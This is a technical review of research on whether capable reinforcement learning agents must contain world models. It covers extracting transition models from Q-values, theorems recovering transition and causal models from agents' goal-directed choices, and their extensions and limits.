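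| Version of the maze | Training goals | Result when planning for new goals |
|---|---|---|
| Every move succeeds | 1 | Optimal |
| Wind turns half of all moves by 90° | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first result relied on the noise trick, with a random penalty for each cell, so it doesn't show that one ordinary goal is enough. In the windy maze, the extraction program was given the five possible next states (the agent's own cell and the four neighbouring cells), so four goals agree with the N − 1 rule. The third result took fewer goals than the theory requires. A teleporting cell has 16 possible next states, and the rule for unknown candidates would require 31 goals.

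The next test was Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Its state consists of two joint angles, two angular velocities and the position of the fingertip. The agent had four goal positions for the fingertip and earned a reward for bringing it within 0.2 of the current goal. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the model that P-learning extracted from them had an error of only 0.00012.

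Surprisingly, a good model can come from bad values. A likely reason is that Q-learning trains each value to be consistent with the values one step later, so the values may all be wrong in similar ways but still change correctly from one state to the next. It may also have helped that the extracted model predicted a small change to the current state. An arm doesn't move far in one time step, so even a model that had learned little would have made small errors.

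Tests on new goals are therefore more convincing than the error figures. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for three goals:

- a fingertip position twice as far out as any training goal;
- a particular pair of joint angles, although different angles can produce the same fingertip position;
- a particular pair of angular velocities, although the agent had never received a reward for its velocity.

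All three policies were close to optimal in the real simulation, even though the velocity goal lay outside the range of velocities that P-learning had sampled. The agent's values contain information about velocity because the time the fingertip takes to reach a target depends on how fast the joints are already moving.

In MountainCar, a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill. One agent was trained on four positions and another on four velocities. The model extracted from the first had an error of 0.0067, and the two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can contain nearly identical models. But the models' closeness also means that they shared most of their errors, which probably come from something the two runs had in common, such as the network design or the extraction procedure. The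 agreement may therefore overstate how similar the agents' own knowledge was.

Across 42 network sizes in Reacher, agents that earned more reward almost always contained more accurate models (the rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98). Network size could be a confounder that improved both reward and model accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that a better model made an agent perform better.

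### Values that already contain the transitions

Some older methods store values from which the transitions are much easier to read. In the simplest case, a goal-conditioned agent has a discount of zero and earns a reward of 1 if the next state is the goal, so its Q-value is the probability of moving to the goal in one step. If the goal is "the door is open", the Q-value for pressing at the closed door is 0.8, the probability that pressing opens it.

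*Temporal Difference Models* (Pong, Gu and colleagues, 2018) develops a version of this idea for continuous environments. The reward is minus the distance between the next state and the goal. If the discount is zero and each action has only one possible result, Q(s, a, g) = 0 exactly when g is the next state, so one can find the next state by searching for a goal with a Q-value of zero. To make such values useful for longer tasks, the paper replaces the discount with a number τ and trains the agent to predict how close it will come to the goal after τ further steps. At τ = 0 the value function is a one-step model. At larger τ it resembles an ordinary Q-function, because the prediction also depends on how the agent behaves in between. On a range of simulated control tasks, the method needed less experience than model-free methods and performed better in the end than purely model-based ones.

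The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, separates an agent's values into a part that depends on transitions and a part that depends on rewards. For each starting state, it stores the expected number of visits to every state, with later visits discounted. A robot that starts at the closed door and follows its greedy policy can expect 1.220 discounted visits to "closed", counting the present one, and 0.878 to "open". Dividing the second number by the first gives 0.72, which is the discount of 0.9 times the button's success rate of 0.8.

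A successor representation describes transitions under only one policy, so it would not show what happens if the robot walks into the closed door. Later versions track totals of chosen features instead of visits to states. Letcher and colleagues point out that these versions handle new rewards only if the rewards are weighted sums of the features. Features that describe the fingertip's position, for instance, would not be enough for Reacher's velocity goal.

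### Requirements for inversion

Inversion can be very sensitive to errors in its inputs. If an engineer believes that the robot's discount is 0.95 when it is actually 0.9, the same Q-value of 0.878 implies that the button works only 38% of the time. Small errors in the Q-value also matter. An estimate of 0.868 implies a success rate of 73%, one of 0.888 implies 88%, and one of 0.91 implies a probability above one. This happens because the robot will soon have the door open anyway, so an open door is worth only slightly more to it than a closed one. Letcher and colleagues' error bound for random results similarly grows when different next states have similar scores for every goal.

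Accurate inversion also recovers only what the values imply, which may be false. The learner that relied on the operator's log assigned pressing a value of 0.9. Inverting this value gives a success rate of 100%, the same mistake the log caused. Inversion could therefore help find an agent's errors, if there is something to compare the extracted model with.

Letcher and colleagues note that their method does not cover environments that the agent can see only in part, or agents that learn no Q-values, and that they have not tested it in very large finite environments. The method recovers a transition function, so it can leave the causal structure within a state undetermined, as with the door and the lamp.

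Even where inversion works, it is rarely the easiest way to get a model. Anyone who can run the environment could press the button a hundred times and count the outcomes. Adamczyk notes that many agents keep a record of past transitions for training, which is already a primitive model. Inversion is most useful when only the finished agent is available.

### When only state values are available

Many agents learn a policy together with a *critic*, a network that estimates V(s) but not the value of each action. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies such a critic in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent sees only part of the map and earns most of its reward from 22 achievements, each of which counts once per episode.

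Researchers edited one aspect of a game state at a time and checked whether the critic's values changed as the rules of the game would suggest. For example, the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe, so they compared four versions of each state, with the diamond, the pickaxe, both or neither. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both in 95.61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random values. The corresponding figure for iron and the stone pickaxe was 87.67%. The critic also valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

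The tests by Naderi and colleagues show that the critic combines the relevant facts correctly, but they do not determine any transition probabilities. A critic could pass them by learning that a reward tends to follow when a diamond and an iron pickaxe occur together, so the tests do not establish the paper's conclusion that the value function contains a world model.

Another of their results shows how the critic can be wrong about causes. When they changed only the agent's inventory, replacing it with one from late in the game, the critic's value fell in both early and late states in 89.1% of the pairs they tested. The agent has no memory of its achievements, and a full inventory normally means it has already collected most of the rewards. But giving the agent tools at the start does not use up any rewards. The critic's estimate is therefore misleading when somebody sets the inventory from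 outside, though it is reasonable when the agent gathered the items itself.

### Did the agent ever use the model?

Letcher and colleagues describe their results as evidence of "hidden generalisation capabilities", but the agent in their experiments chose its actions by comparing Q-values. P-learning constructed the model only after training had ended, and a separate planning program used it to reach the new goals. The Reacher agent could not have pursued a target velocity by itself, because it had Q-values for only four fingertip positions.

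The experiments therefore establish that the agent's values *contain* a world model. They don't establish that the agent uses one.

Extraction can still make the knowledge usable by others. In Reacher, P-learning took less than ten seconds, and an engineer can query the resulting model about any state and action. The model is usually another neural network, though, so it predicts transitions without providing explicit rules.

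Temporal difference models are closer to practical use. In one version, the planner searches for a sequence of actions and states in which each step has a Q-value of zero, which means the Q-function predicts that the step is possible. If further training changes what the Q-function implies about an action, the plan also changes.

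## Must a capable policy contain a model of its environment?

Many agents have no Q-values from which to recover a transition function, and often an outsider can observe only what the agent does. Watching it perform a single task, such as getting through the closed door, reveals little about the transition function. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can pursue many goals well enough, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out an approximate transition function.

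### What the theorem assumes

The environment is an MDP without rewards or a discount factor, because goals take the place of rewards. It has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the whole state and is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

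A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "get to the button and press it", each of which the agent has to achieve immediately, at the next time step or eventually. The number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A *composite* goal consists of several sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any of them. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare how likely each option is to succeed.

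The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, it only has to satisfy

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

where δ is the *failure rate*. If δ is 0.04 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 48% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design.

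### Finding the point where the agent switches

The proof turns questions about probabilities into choices between actions. Suppose that the door now closes again behind the robot, and that a corridor leads back to the button. (In the original example, going through the door ended the episode, so the robot could never return.) The robot receives a composite goal with two alternatives:

- *Press* first. Then, of the next 25 presses at the closed door, at most k open it.
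- *Go* first. Then, of the next 25 presses at the closed door, more than k open it.

The first action does not count as one of the 25 tries. It only commits the robot to one of the alternatives before it has seen any results. After that, the robot does the same thing in both cases: it returns to the closed door, presses the button and sees what happens. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the better alternative depends only on k and the button's success rate. With a success rate of 0.8, the probabilities are:

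| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better first action | Failure rate that would permit the other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.220 | 0.780 | Go | 72% |
| 19 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Go | 38% |
| 20 | 0.579 | 0.421 | Press | 27% |
| 21 | 0.766 | 0.234 | Press | 69% |

An optimal robot switches from *go* to *press* at k = 20. Dividing 20 by the 25 tries gives 0.8, the button's success rate. In general, an optimal agent switches at the median number of successes, which always differs from the average by at most one.

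A suboptimal agent may pick the worse alternative, but only if the two are close enough. A robot with a failure rate of 4% must make the same choices as an optimal one here, so the estimate is exactly right. The exact match is partly luck, because an optimal robot would switch at k = 20 for any success rate between about 0.78 and 0.82.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function. Each combination takes up to 25 questions, or about five if the questioner keeps halving the range that contains the switch. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only this small family of goals.

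### How accurate is the recovered model?

Each try adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the button and pressing it and one for the result. With the opening action, 25 tries therefore make a goal of depth 51. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For n = 51, δ = 0.04 and P = 0.8, the error is at most about 0.08. Halving it takes roughly four times the depth. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent that is only a tenth as successful as the best possible one at goals of depth 2,001 would still reveal a probability of 0.8 to within 0.04.

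An agent can be highly competent by this measure and still know nothing about a rare accident. Suppose that pressing the button sets off an alarm 1% of the time. The guaranteed error is then about 0.02, twice the probability itself. With 25 presses, there is a 78% chance that the alarm never rings, so an optimal robot always bets on "at most k" alarms, even for k = 0. A robot that had never learned about the alarm would make the same choices. At 25 presses, this is true for any event with a probability below about 2.7%. For the 1% alarm, an optimal robot's bets would begin to reflect the alarm only at 69 presses, when at least one alarm becomes more likely than none.

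### Agents that look only one step ahead

The formula gives no bound for goals of depth 1, where it would divide by zero. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that no other method could give one either. An agent that is optimal for every goal about the next time step need not contain a world model, and its policy places no limits on any single transition probability.

For example, suppose the robot presses when asked to have the door open at the next step, and walks into the door when asked to have it closed. These choices are compatible with any success rate from 0 to 1, because the two actions might have identical effects, and then either would be optimal for both goals. If we could rule out ties, we would know that pressing opens the door more often than walking into it does, but not how often either action opens it.

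### An experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, using ten agents for each amount of experience. To recover a model, they used simpler goals than those in the proof. The agent chose between trying to make a transition occur several times in a row and trying to make it fail to occur several times in a row.

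The mean error in the recovered probabilities was:

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

The method worked even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions. At every depth and level of experience, they failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agents. But their average failure rate was low enough for the method to work in practice.

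Deeper goals reduced the error up to a depth of about 50 and made little difference after that. The remaining error probably came from the agents themselves. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience has tried each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered almost everything these agents had learned, including their estimation errors.

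However, the agents were model-based. Each learned a transition model and used it to decide which alternative to pursue. The recovery program had access only to the agents' choices, so the experiment fairly tests whether choices reveal a model. But it provides no evidence about agents trained without a model, the case in which the theorem is surprising.

### Random choices and incomplete observations

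Many learned policies choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, as long as their failure rate is below 50%. At 50%, an agent could meet the requirement by flipping a coin whenever it had to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. With 25 tries and a failure rate of 4%, the largest possible error for the button rises from 0.08 to about 0.16.

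Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. Written out in full, "at most k or more than k" lists every possible sequence of 25 results, over 33 million in all. For deterministic agents, goals with only two sequences, much like those in the experiment, are enough. For instance, a robot choosing between opening the door seven times running (0.8⁷ = 0.21) and failing once (0.2) should prefer the seven successes, but it should prefer the single failure to eight successes (0.8⁸ = 0.17). If the robot is optimal, these two choices alone show that the button's success rate is between about 0.797 and 0.812. As the goals get deeper, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

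More surprisingly, Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds for agents that see only part of the state, even if all states look the same to them. If someone covers the robot's camera, the robot still has to know how reliable the button is to choose between "at most 20" and "more than 20". After choosing, it can act at random, because the goal sets no time limit and the robot will eventually have pressed the button 25 times at the closed door, though it might succeed without knowing it.

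This result depends on defining the goals by the true state of the door, whether or not the robot can see it. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, a robot with a covered camera could be optimal without knowing anything about the button. Cifuentes acknowledges that a time limit or a penalty for delay might also make the result false.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, argues that success under partial observability does not generally reveal the transition function. Different hidden environments can produce the same observations for every action, so an agent can do equally well without knowing which one it is in. This result is compatible with the other proof, despite appearing to contradict it, because Nayebi considers predictions about observations, while the goals in the other proof are about true states. For real agents, goals about observations are usually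 the more natural choice, since nobody can reward or correct an agent for results that have no observable effects.

For environments that the agent can see in full, Nayebi replaces the failure rate for every goal with an average over the test goals. This change brings the theory closer to the experiment with 20 states and extends it to random policies. The argument is that when one outcome is clearly more likely, a good agent can rarely bet on the other. At k = 19, for example, the robot's alternatives have probabilities of 0.383 and 0.617. If it falls short of the optimum by 4% on this goal, it can choose the less likely alternative at most 11% of the time. When the odds are nearly even, wrong choices barely lower the agent's performance, so they reveal little about what it knows.

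An average guarantee also has drawbacks. Part of the error bound does not shrink with more tries, and the average error can be low even when the error on an important transition is large. In the environment with 20 states, at least three quarters of conceivable transitions never happen, so an agent could achieve a low average error by getting these right.

The recovered probabilities describe the effects of the agent's actions, but Nayebi points out that they do not settle counterfactual questions, such as whether a second button would have worked when the first one failed. This is true even if the agent is optimal for all test goals.

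### What memory has to hold

These theorems assume a fixed environment, which an agent could have learned all about in advance. But an agent may have to work out which of several environments it is in. For that case, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that is close to optimal in both must have different memories when it reaches that state. If its memories were the same, it would act the same way in both environments and go wrong in at least one.

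This does not mean that the memory contains a model. An agent could remember "use the left button" without retaining anything about what the button does. Yamin and colleagues therefore add the stronger condition that the memory must be sufficient to predict the values of a range of test goals about the next state. They prove that one can then compute the local transition probabilities from the memory, approximately and only as far as the test goals distinguish between outcomes. This result depends largely on the added condition, since values for such goals are already predictions about what each action leads to.

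The experiment used ForkWorld, a grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent knows which arm it should reach. In the normal version, the actions *up* and *down* move the agent in those directions. In the swapped version, each moves it in the opposite direction. The agent can find out which version it is in only by trying one of these actions at the fork.

After training, Yamin and colleagues fitted a small network to predict the agent's next position from its memory and its action. For comparison, they also counted how often one would be wrong by always guessing the most common next position. The error figures below are for the fork:

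| Agent | Success rate | Prediction error using the agent's memory | Error when always guessing the most common position |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 28% | 28% |
| Remembers the last few steps and actions | 88% | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% | 17% | 46% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and its own actions | 78% | 28% | 48% |
| No memory, but receives the version as an input | 100% | 0% | 50% |
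| Recurrent network, receives the version as an input | 78% | 0% | 52% |

(For agents without a memory, the prediction uses the activations of the network's last hidden layer.)

When the agents first reached the fork, a probe trained to identify the version did no better than chance. After they had tried an arm and come back, the probe was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory, but still only 50% of the time for the agent without memory.

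These results support the view that successful agents remember what they have found out, but they are not a strict test of the theorem. The theorem compares an agent with one that knows the version from the start, and an agent that has to guess when it first reaches the fork cannot come close enough to that standard. The theorem also does not explain why the agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, when committing to one action would have achieved 50%. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals during training, which left the agent wavering at the fork.

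The table also shows that a more successful agent does not always have a more readable memory. Among the agents that had to infer the version, the one that remembered only a few steps was the most successful, but its memory improved the predictions less than the memories of the two recurrent networks did. Lack of information cannot explain all the failures, because a recurrent network that received the version as an input still failed 22% of the time.

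### Older arguments about internal models

The idea that a successful agent must contain a model is much older than these proofs. Its best-known version is the *good regulator theorem*, from Conant and Ashby's "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" (1970). According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then interpret this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state. But the policy could assign the same action to every state, so under this interpretation a heater that is always on would count as a model of the room.

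Nayebi connects this weakness with agents that look only one step ahead. A constant policy can be good enough for immediate control, but it fails when a task requires coordinating several steps. Deeper goals force an agent's policy to reflect probabilities.

*Representation theorems* start from an agent's preferences. Leonard Savage's, the most famous, shows that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality, the agent acts as if it maximises expected utility under a particular set of beliefs. An observer can work out these beliefs from the choices, but they need not be true. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random, which did not need to learn anything. Their own theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so it recovers the real transition probabilities.

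The same procedure can also recover an agent's beliefs if we assume instead that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not that model is right. Its switching points then reveal that model. For example, a robot that learned from the human operator's misleading log believes that pressing the button always works. It would bet on "more than 24" successes in 25 presses, and the procedure would give a success rate of 100%. With the real button, it would win this bet only 0.4% of the time, so it would not meet the original theorem's standard of competence.

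The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from continual interaction between perception and action, without explicit representations. Richens and colleagues accept that the success of model-free agents has largely supported this view, but they take their theorem to show that there is no model-free path to general agents.

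### Is there a model-free path?

Richens and colleagues are clearly right in one sense. If an agent meets the theorem's conditions, its policy determines an approximate transition function, however the agent was trained. Training such an agent is therefore at least as hard as learning the transition function, because anyone who had the agent could recover the function by querying its policy enough times. In an environment too complex or unpredictable to model, no training method can produce an agent that meets the conditions.

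But "model-free" describes how an agent learns, and the theorem does not rule out any way of learning, so a model-free method could still produce a competent agent. The theorem also does not show that it is easier to learn a model first and then plan with it. The transition function might be a by-product of training, which nobody ever has to compute.

The theorem also does not show that the agent stores the probabilities or plans with them. For example, a robot could use a table that lists the right first action for each k from 0 to 25, with *go* for the first 20 entries and *press* for the remaining six. We can calculate the button's success rate from the point where the entries switch, but the table doesn't store that rate. If the button wears out and works only one time in ten, 18 of the 26 entries have to change, whereas a robot that plans with a stored model can correct one number. The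 two robots behave identically until the button wears out, so any theorem about their behaviour up to then applies to both.

Brooks could also object that the robot has to commit itself to an alternative before its first try, so it cannot use the world as its own model. If it could press the button 25 times before choosing, it could choose by counting the successes, without knowing anything about the button in advance. The theorem applies to agents that already know their environment well enough to make the right choice immediately. Richens and colleagues recognise that agents that cannot learn a good model in advance will have to learn as they act. Even then, the robot would have to remember its count, so it would still need information about the button. Brooks's claim is most defensible as a claim about explicit representations. An agent can be competent without storing a readable model,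 but it still needs information about what its actions do.

The conclusion is arguably also almost built into the assumptions. Choosing between "at most 20" and "more than 20" successes amounts to answering a question about a probability, so correct choices naturally reveal that probability. The theorem is still informative because it shows exactly how much depth and competence are necessary for a given accuracy. But an agent that succeeds at ordinary tasks may not succeed at these goals. Nayebi makes the related point that goals can force an agent to make a distinction only if they test it.

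Judging an agent by its behaviour can also underestimate what it has learned, because it may have an accurate model but plan badly with it. Methods that examine its internal activations might then find knowledge that its choices don't show.

### How well do the assumptions fit agents in 2026?

The extensions have removed some of the original restrictions. Random policies and average success are no longer serious obstacles, and there are partial results for agents that see only part of their environment. But Cifuentes and Nayebi both still assume that the environment is finite and never changes, and that the agent can reach every state from every other. These assumptions are hard to satisfy outside a laboratory. An agent that works on the web cannot unsend a message or always cancel a purchase, and the sites it visits change. The tests also rely on repeating the same step in the same state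 many times, which is impossible for an action that can't be undone. These are often the actions for which people most want to know what the agent expects to happen.

The size of real environments is also a problem. Even 20 states and five actions make 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each needing its own series of questions, and nobody could list all the states of a web browser. Agents that already accept arbitrary goals in temporal logic, the formal language the theorem uses for goals, would be a more suitable place to start. Richens and colleagues suggest recovering models from these agents to find errors in their behaviour.

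Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that one failure rate applies to every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal deterministic policy that considers only the current state and the goal cannot maintain any fixed failure rate below 100% as goals get deeper without limit. This limits the claim that greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. However, their proof does not cover agents that remember earlier steps, and the original theorem allows for such agents.

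Lu and colleagues expect capable agents to know only parts of their environments. On the web, an agent's success often depends on a few critical steps, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting an order, and the agent may be wrong about much else without affecting the result. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent rarely fails at these goals, an observer can estimate the transition's probability from the agent's choices, whatever the agent knows about the rest of the environment. For a button that works 80% of the time, with 25 tries and a failure rate of 4%, the estimate is off by at most about 0.03.

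This seems a much better fit for agents whose abilities are uneven. However, the procedure that certifies a transition takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. An engineer who has measured how often a login succeeds could use the procedure to check whether an agent's choices reflect that rate, but it cannot certify what an agent knows about a step that nobody has measured.

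## When must that model be causal?

A robot that can pursue enough multi-step goals must contain an approximate transition function. But a transition function may not determine which variables within the state cause which others, and this matters once something other than the robot changes the environment.

Suppose a lamp sits beside the button that works only when the power is on, and the lamp and the power are on during the same 80% of time steps and off during the rest. This pattern would arise if the power supply lit the lamp, or if a light sensor facing the lamp switched on the button's power. None of the robot's actions affects the lamp or the power, so both wirings have the same transition function and the same best plan for every goal.

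Now a cleaner sticks opaque tape over the lamp. Under the first wiring, the power is still on 80% of the time, so pressing the button usually works. Under the second, no light reaches the sensor and the button doesn't work, so the robot should take a detour. A robot that reliably chooses well after such changes must have some information about the wiring. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that an agent that copes well enough with a large set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

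*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, explains the intuition by working backwards from an agent's aim. To keep achieving that aim despite disturbances, the agent has to account for whatever directly affects it, then whatever affects those things, and so on.

### Decisions, utilities and shifts

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a *causal influence diagram*, a causal Bayesian network with three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent the environment's variables. The decision node represents the agent's choice, and the arrows into it come from the variables the agent observes. The utility node represents what the agent tries to maximise, and its value is a fixed function of its parents. The diagram contains no probabilities for the decision, because those come from the agent's policy.

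In the robot's diagram, the lamp and the power are chance nodes, and the decision is whether to press the button or take the detour. Pressing earns 1 if the power is on and 0 if it is off, while the detour always earns 0.6. Arrows run from the lamp to the decision, from the decision to the utility, and from the power to the utility. A fourth arrow connects the lamp and the power, and its direction depends on the wiring.

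The theorem represents changes to the environment as *local interventions*. A local intervention σ replaces a variable's value v with f(v), where f is a fixed rule that ignores all other variables:

P(v | parents; σ) = Σ P(v′ | parents), summed over all v′ with f(v′) = v

The tape is a local intervention that makes the lamp dark, whatever it would have done otherwise. Swapping "lit" and "dark" is also local, even though the lamp would still depend on the power under the first wiring. Making the lamp copy the power is not local, because under the second wiring the lamp and the power would each determine the other. Local interventions make sense whichever way the arrows point, so an observer can use them without knowing the causal graph in advance.

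A *mixture* applies one local intervention with some probability and another the rest of the time, for example tape on 70% of days and a power cut on the other 30%. Mixtures can produce any probability distribution over the environment's variables.

The theorem has two further conditions:

- **The task is unmediated.** The agent's decision does not affect any part of the environment that in turn affects the utility. Image classification is a typical case, because choosing a label does not change the picture. The robot's choice also qualifies, since neither option changes the lamp or the power.
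- **The task is domain dependent.** No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables. If the detour earned 2, the robot could always take it without knowing anything about the power.

The agent receives a description of the change but cannot retrain afterwards. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and must work out what it implies for each patient without first trying random decisions to see what happens.

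### What robust agents must have learned

The first theorem covers an agent that always chooses optimally. In almost all environments that meet the conditions, the agent's policies under all mixtures of local interventions exactly determine the causal graph and the joint probability distribution of all variables upstream of the utility, including those the agent never observes.

The second theorem allows for mistakes. The agent's regret must stay below some limit δ after every change:

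expected utility of the agent's policy ≥ expected utility of the best policy − δ

An observer can then recover an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow at most linearly with δ. The recovered graph contains no false arrows but may lack arrows for weak effects.

The third theorem proves the converse, that anyone with the causal model can compute the best policy after any such change, for any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret is at most proportional to the error. A good causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for adapting to these changes.

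This holds regardless of how the agent was trained or what is inside it. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning it contains one. As with the theorem on multi-step goals, this does not show that the agent uses the model.

### Recovering an arrow from the robot's choices

The proof uses mixtures to find the exact point at which the agent's best decision changes. Let p be the unknown probability that the power is on when there is tape over the lamp. If the first wiring is the real one, an observer can find p as follows:

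1. Tell the robot about the tape and see what it does. Pressing earns 0.8 on average, so it presses.
2. Find a second intervention that makes pressing the wrong choice. The utility function is enough to find one, because pressing earns nothing when someone has cut the power.
3. Offer the robot a mixture. With probability q, there is only tape over the lamp. With probability 1 − q, there is tape over the lamp and someone has also cut the power. The robot knows q but not which of the two has happened, and the lamp looks dark either way.
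4. Vary q and record where the robot switches between the detour and the button.

Pressing now earns q × p on average, so the robot should press if q × p is more than 0.6. It switches at q = 0.75, so p = 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

The observer then repeats the procedure with the lamp held lit by a battery. If tape makes the detour the better choice, as it does under the second wiring, the other part of the mixture has to make pressing better, so the observer forces the power on instead of cutting it. The results for an optimal robot are:

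| Actual wiring | Lamp held | Power in the other part of the mixture | Robot switches at | Recovered probability that the power is on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power lights the lamp | Dark | Cut | q = 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Power lights the lamp | Lit | Cut | q = 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Lamp switches on the power | Dark | Forced on | q = 0.40 | 0 |
| Lamp switches on the power | Lit | Cut | q = 0.60 | 1 |

There is an arrow from the lamp to the power only under the second wiring, because the lamp determines the power there and has no effect on it under the first.

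The full proof applies the same idea to one variable at a time. The observer holds all the other variables fixed, so the remaining variable depends only on its direct causes. If setting one of the fixed variables to a different value changes the recovered probability, that fixed variable is a direct cause of the remaining one. The observer starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards, using the probabilities already found.

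Some variables matter only as evidence. Under the first wiring, the lamp affects the robot's reward only by informing its choice. Suppose the bulb fails 10% of the time when the power is on. With probability q, the observer forces the power on and leaves the lamp alone. Otherwise, the observer cuts the power and keeps the lamp dark. A robot that sees a dark lamp should press only if q is above about 0.94, because at lower values a failed bulb is too unlikely to be the explanation. The observer can therefore infer how often the bulb fails from the value of q at which the robot starts to press.

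If the robot can make mistakes, the switching point becomes less precise. In the first row of the table, a regret limit of 0.03 allows the robot to choose either action when q is between about 0.71 and 0.79, so the recovered probability could be from 0.76 to 0.84. Doubling the limit to 0.06 roughly doubles this range, to between 0.73 and 0.89. If the tape lowered the true probability only from 0.80 to 0.78, the observer might miss this weak effect with either limit.

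### A test on 1,000 random environments

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 environments, each with two hidden yes/no variables, X and Y, and a decision with two options. They randomly chose the probabilities, the utility function and the direction of the arrow between X and Y for each environment. The recovery program had the utility function and could intervene on X and Y, but it could observe only the agent's decisions.

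They varied the regret limit relative to the difference in expected utility between the two options before any intervention. With the limit at 30% of this difference, the program still found the correct direction of the arrow in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. Errors appeared to grow less than proportionally with the regret limit. In a few cases, too few samples led to impossible probabilities, so the program guessed at random.

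A program made these agents' decisions without any learning. It calculated the optimal decision from the true environment and chose at random whenever the worse option was within the regret limit. The simulation therefore shows that the recovery method tolerates fairly large mistakes, but not that training produces such policies. Real mistakes may also be less random than the simulated ones, for example if an agent consistently overestimates how reliable a button is.

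### When actions change the environment

Most reinforcement learning tasks are mediated, meaning that an agent's actions change the state, which affects later rewards. Richens and Everitt expected their theorems to extend to such tasks. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model in these tasks too.

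An earlier workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), describes the recovery algorithm, LearnCID. In one example, an agent controls a garden sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The agent knows the month and earns a reward for wet grass, minus a penalty for using the sprinkler. The task is mediated because the decision affects the grass and the grass affects the reward.

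LearnCID uses the same kind of switching point. In a small example, the agent's decision affects a variable B, which may affect a variable A, and the agent earns 1 if its decision matches A. The observer holds B at 0 and mixes this with an intervention that sets A to 1. The best decision switches at q = 5/7, so A is 0 with probability 0.7 when B is 0. Repeating this with B held at 1 gives a probability of 0.1 that A is 0, which shows that B causes A.

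However, the workshop version of LearnCID takes a large part of the causal model as given. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects, what else directly affects them, and how likely each of their values is given those causes. In the sprinkler example, the observer must know how likely the grass is to be wet for each combination of rain or no rain and sprinkler on or off. LearnCID could then recover how likely rain is in each month. It recovers causes elsewhere in the environment but not the immediate effects of the agent's own actions. The method from the theorem on multi-step goals recovers information about those effects, so the two methods might complement each other, although they rely on different abilities in the agent.

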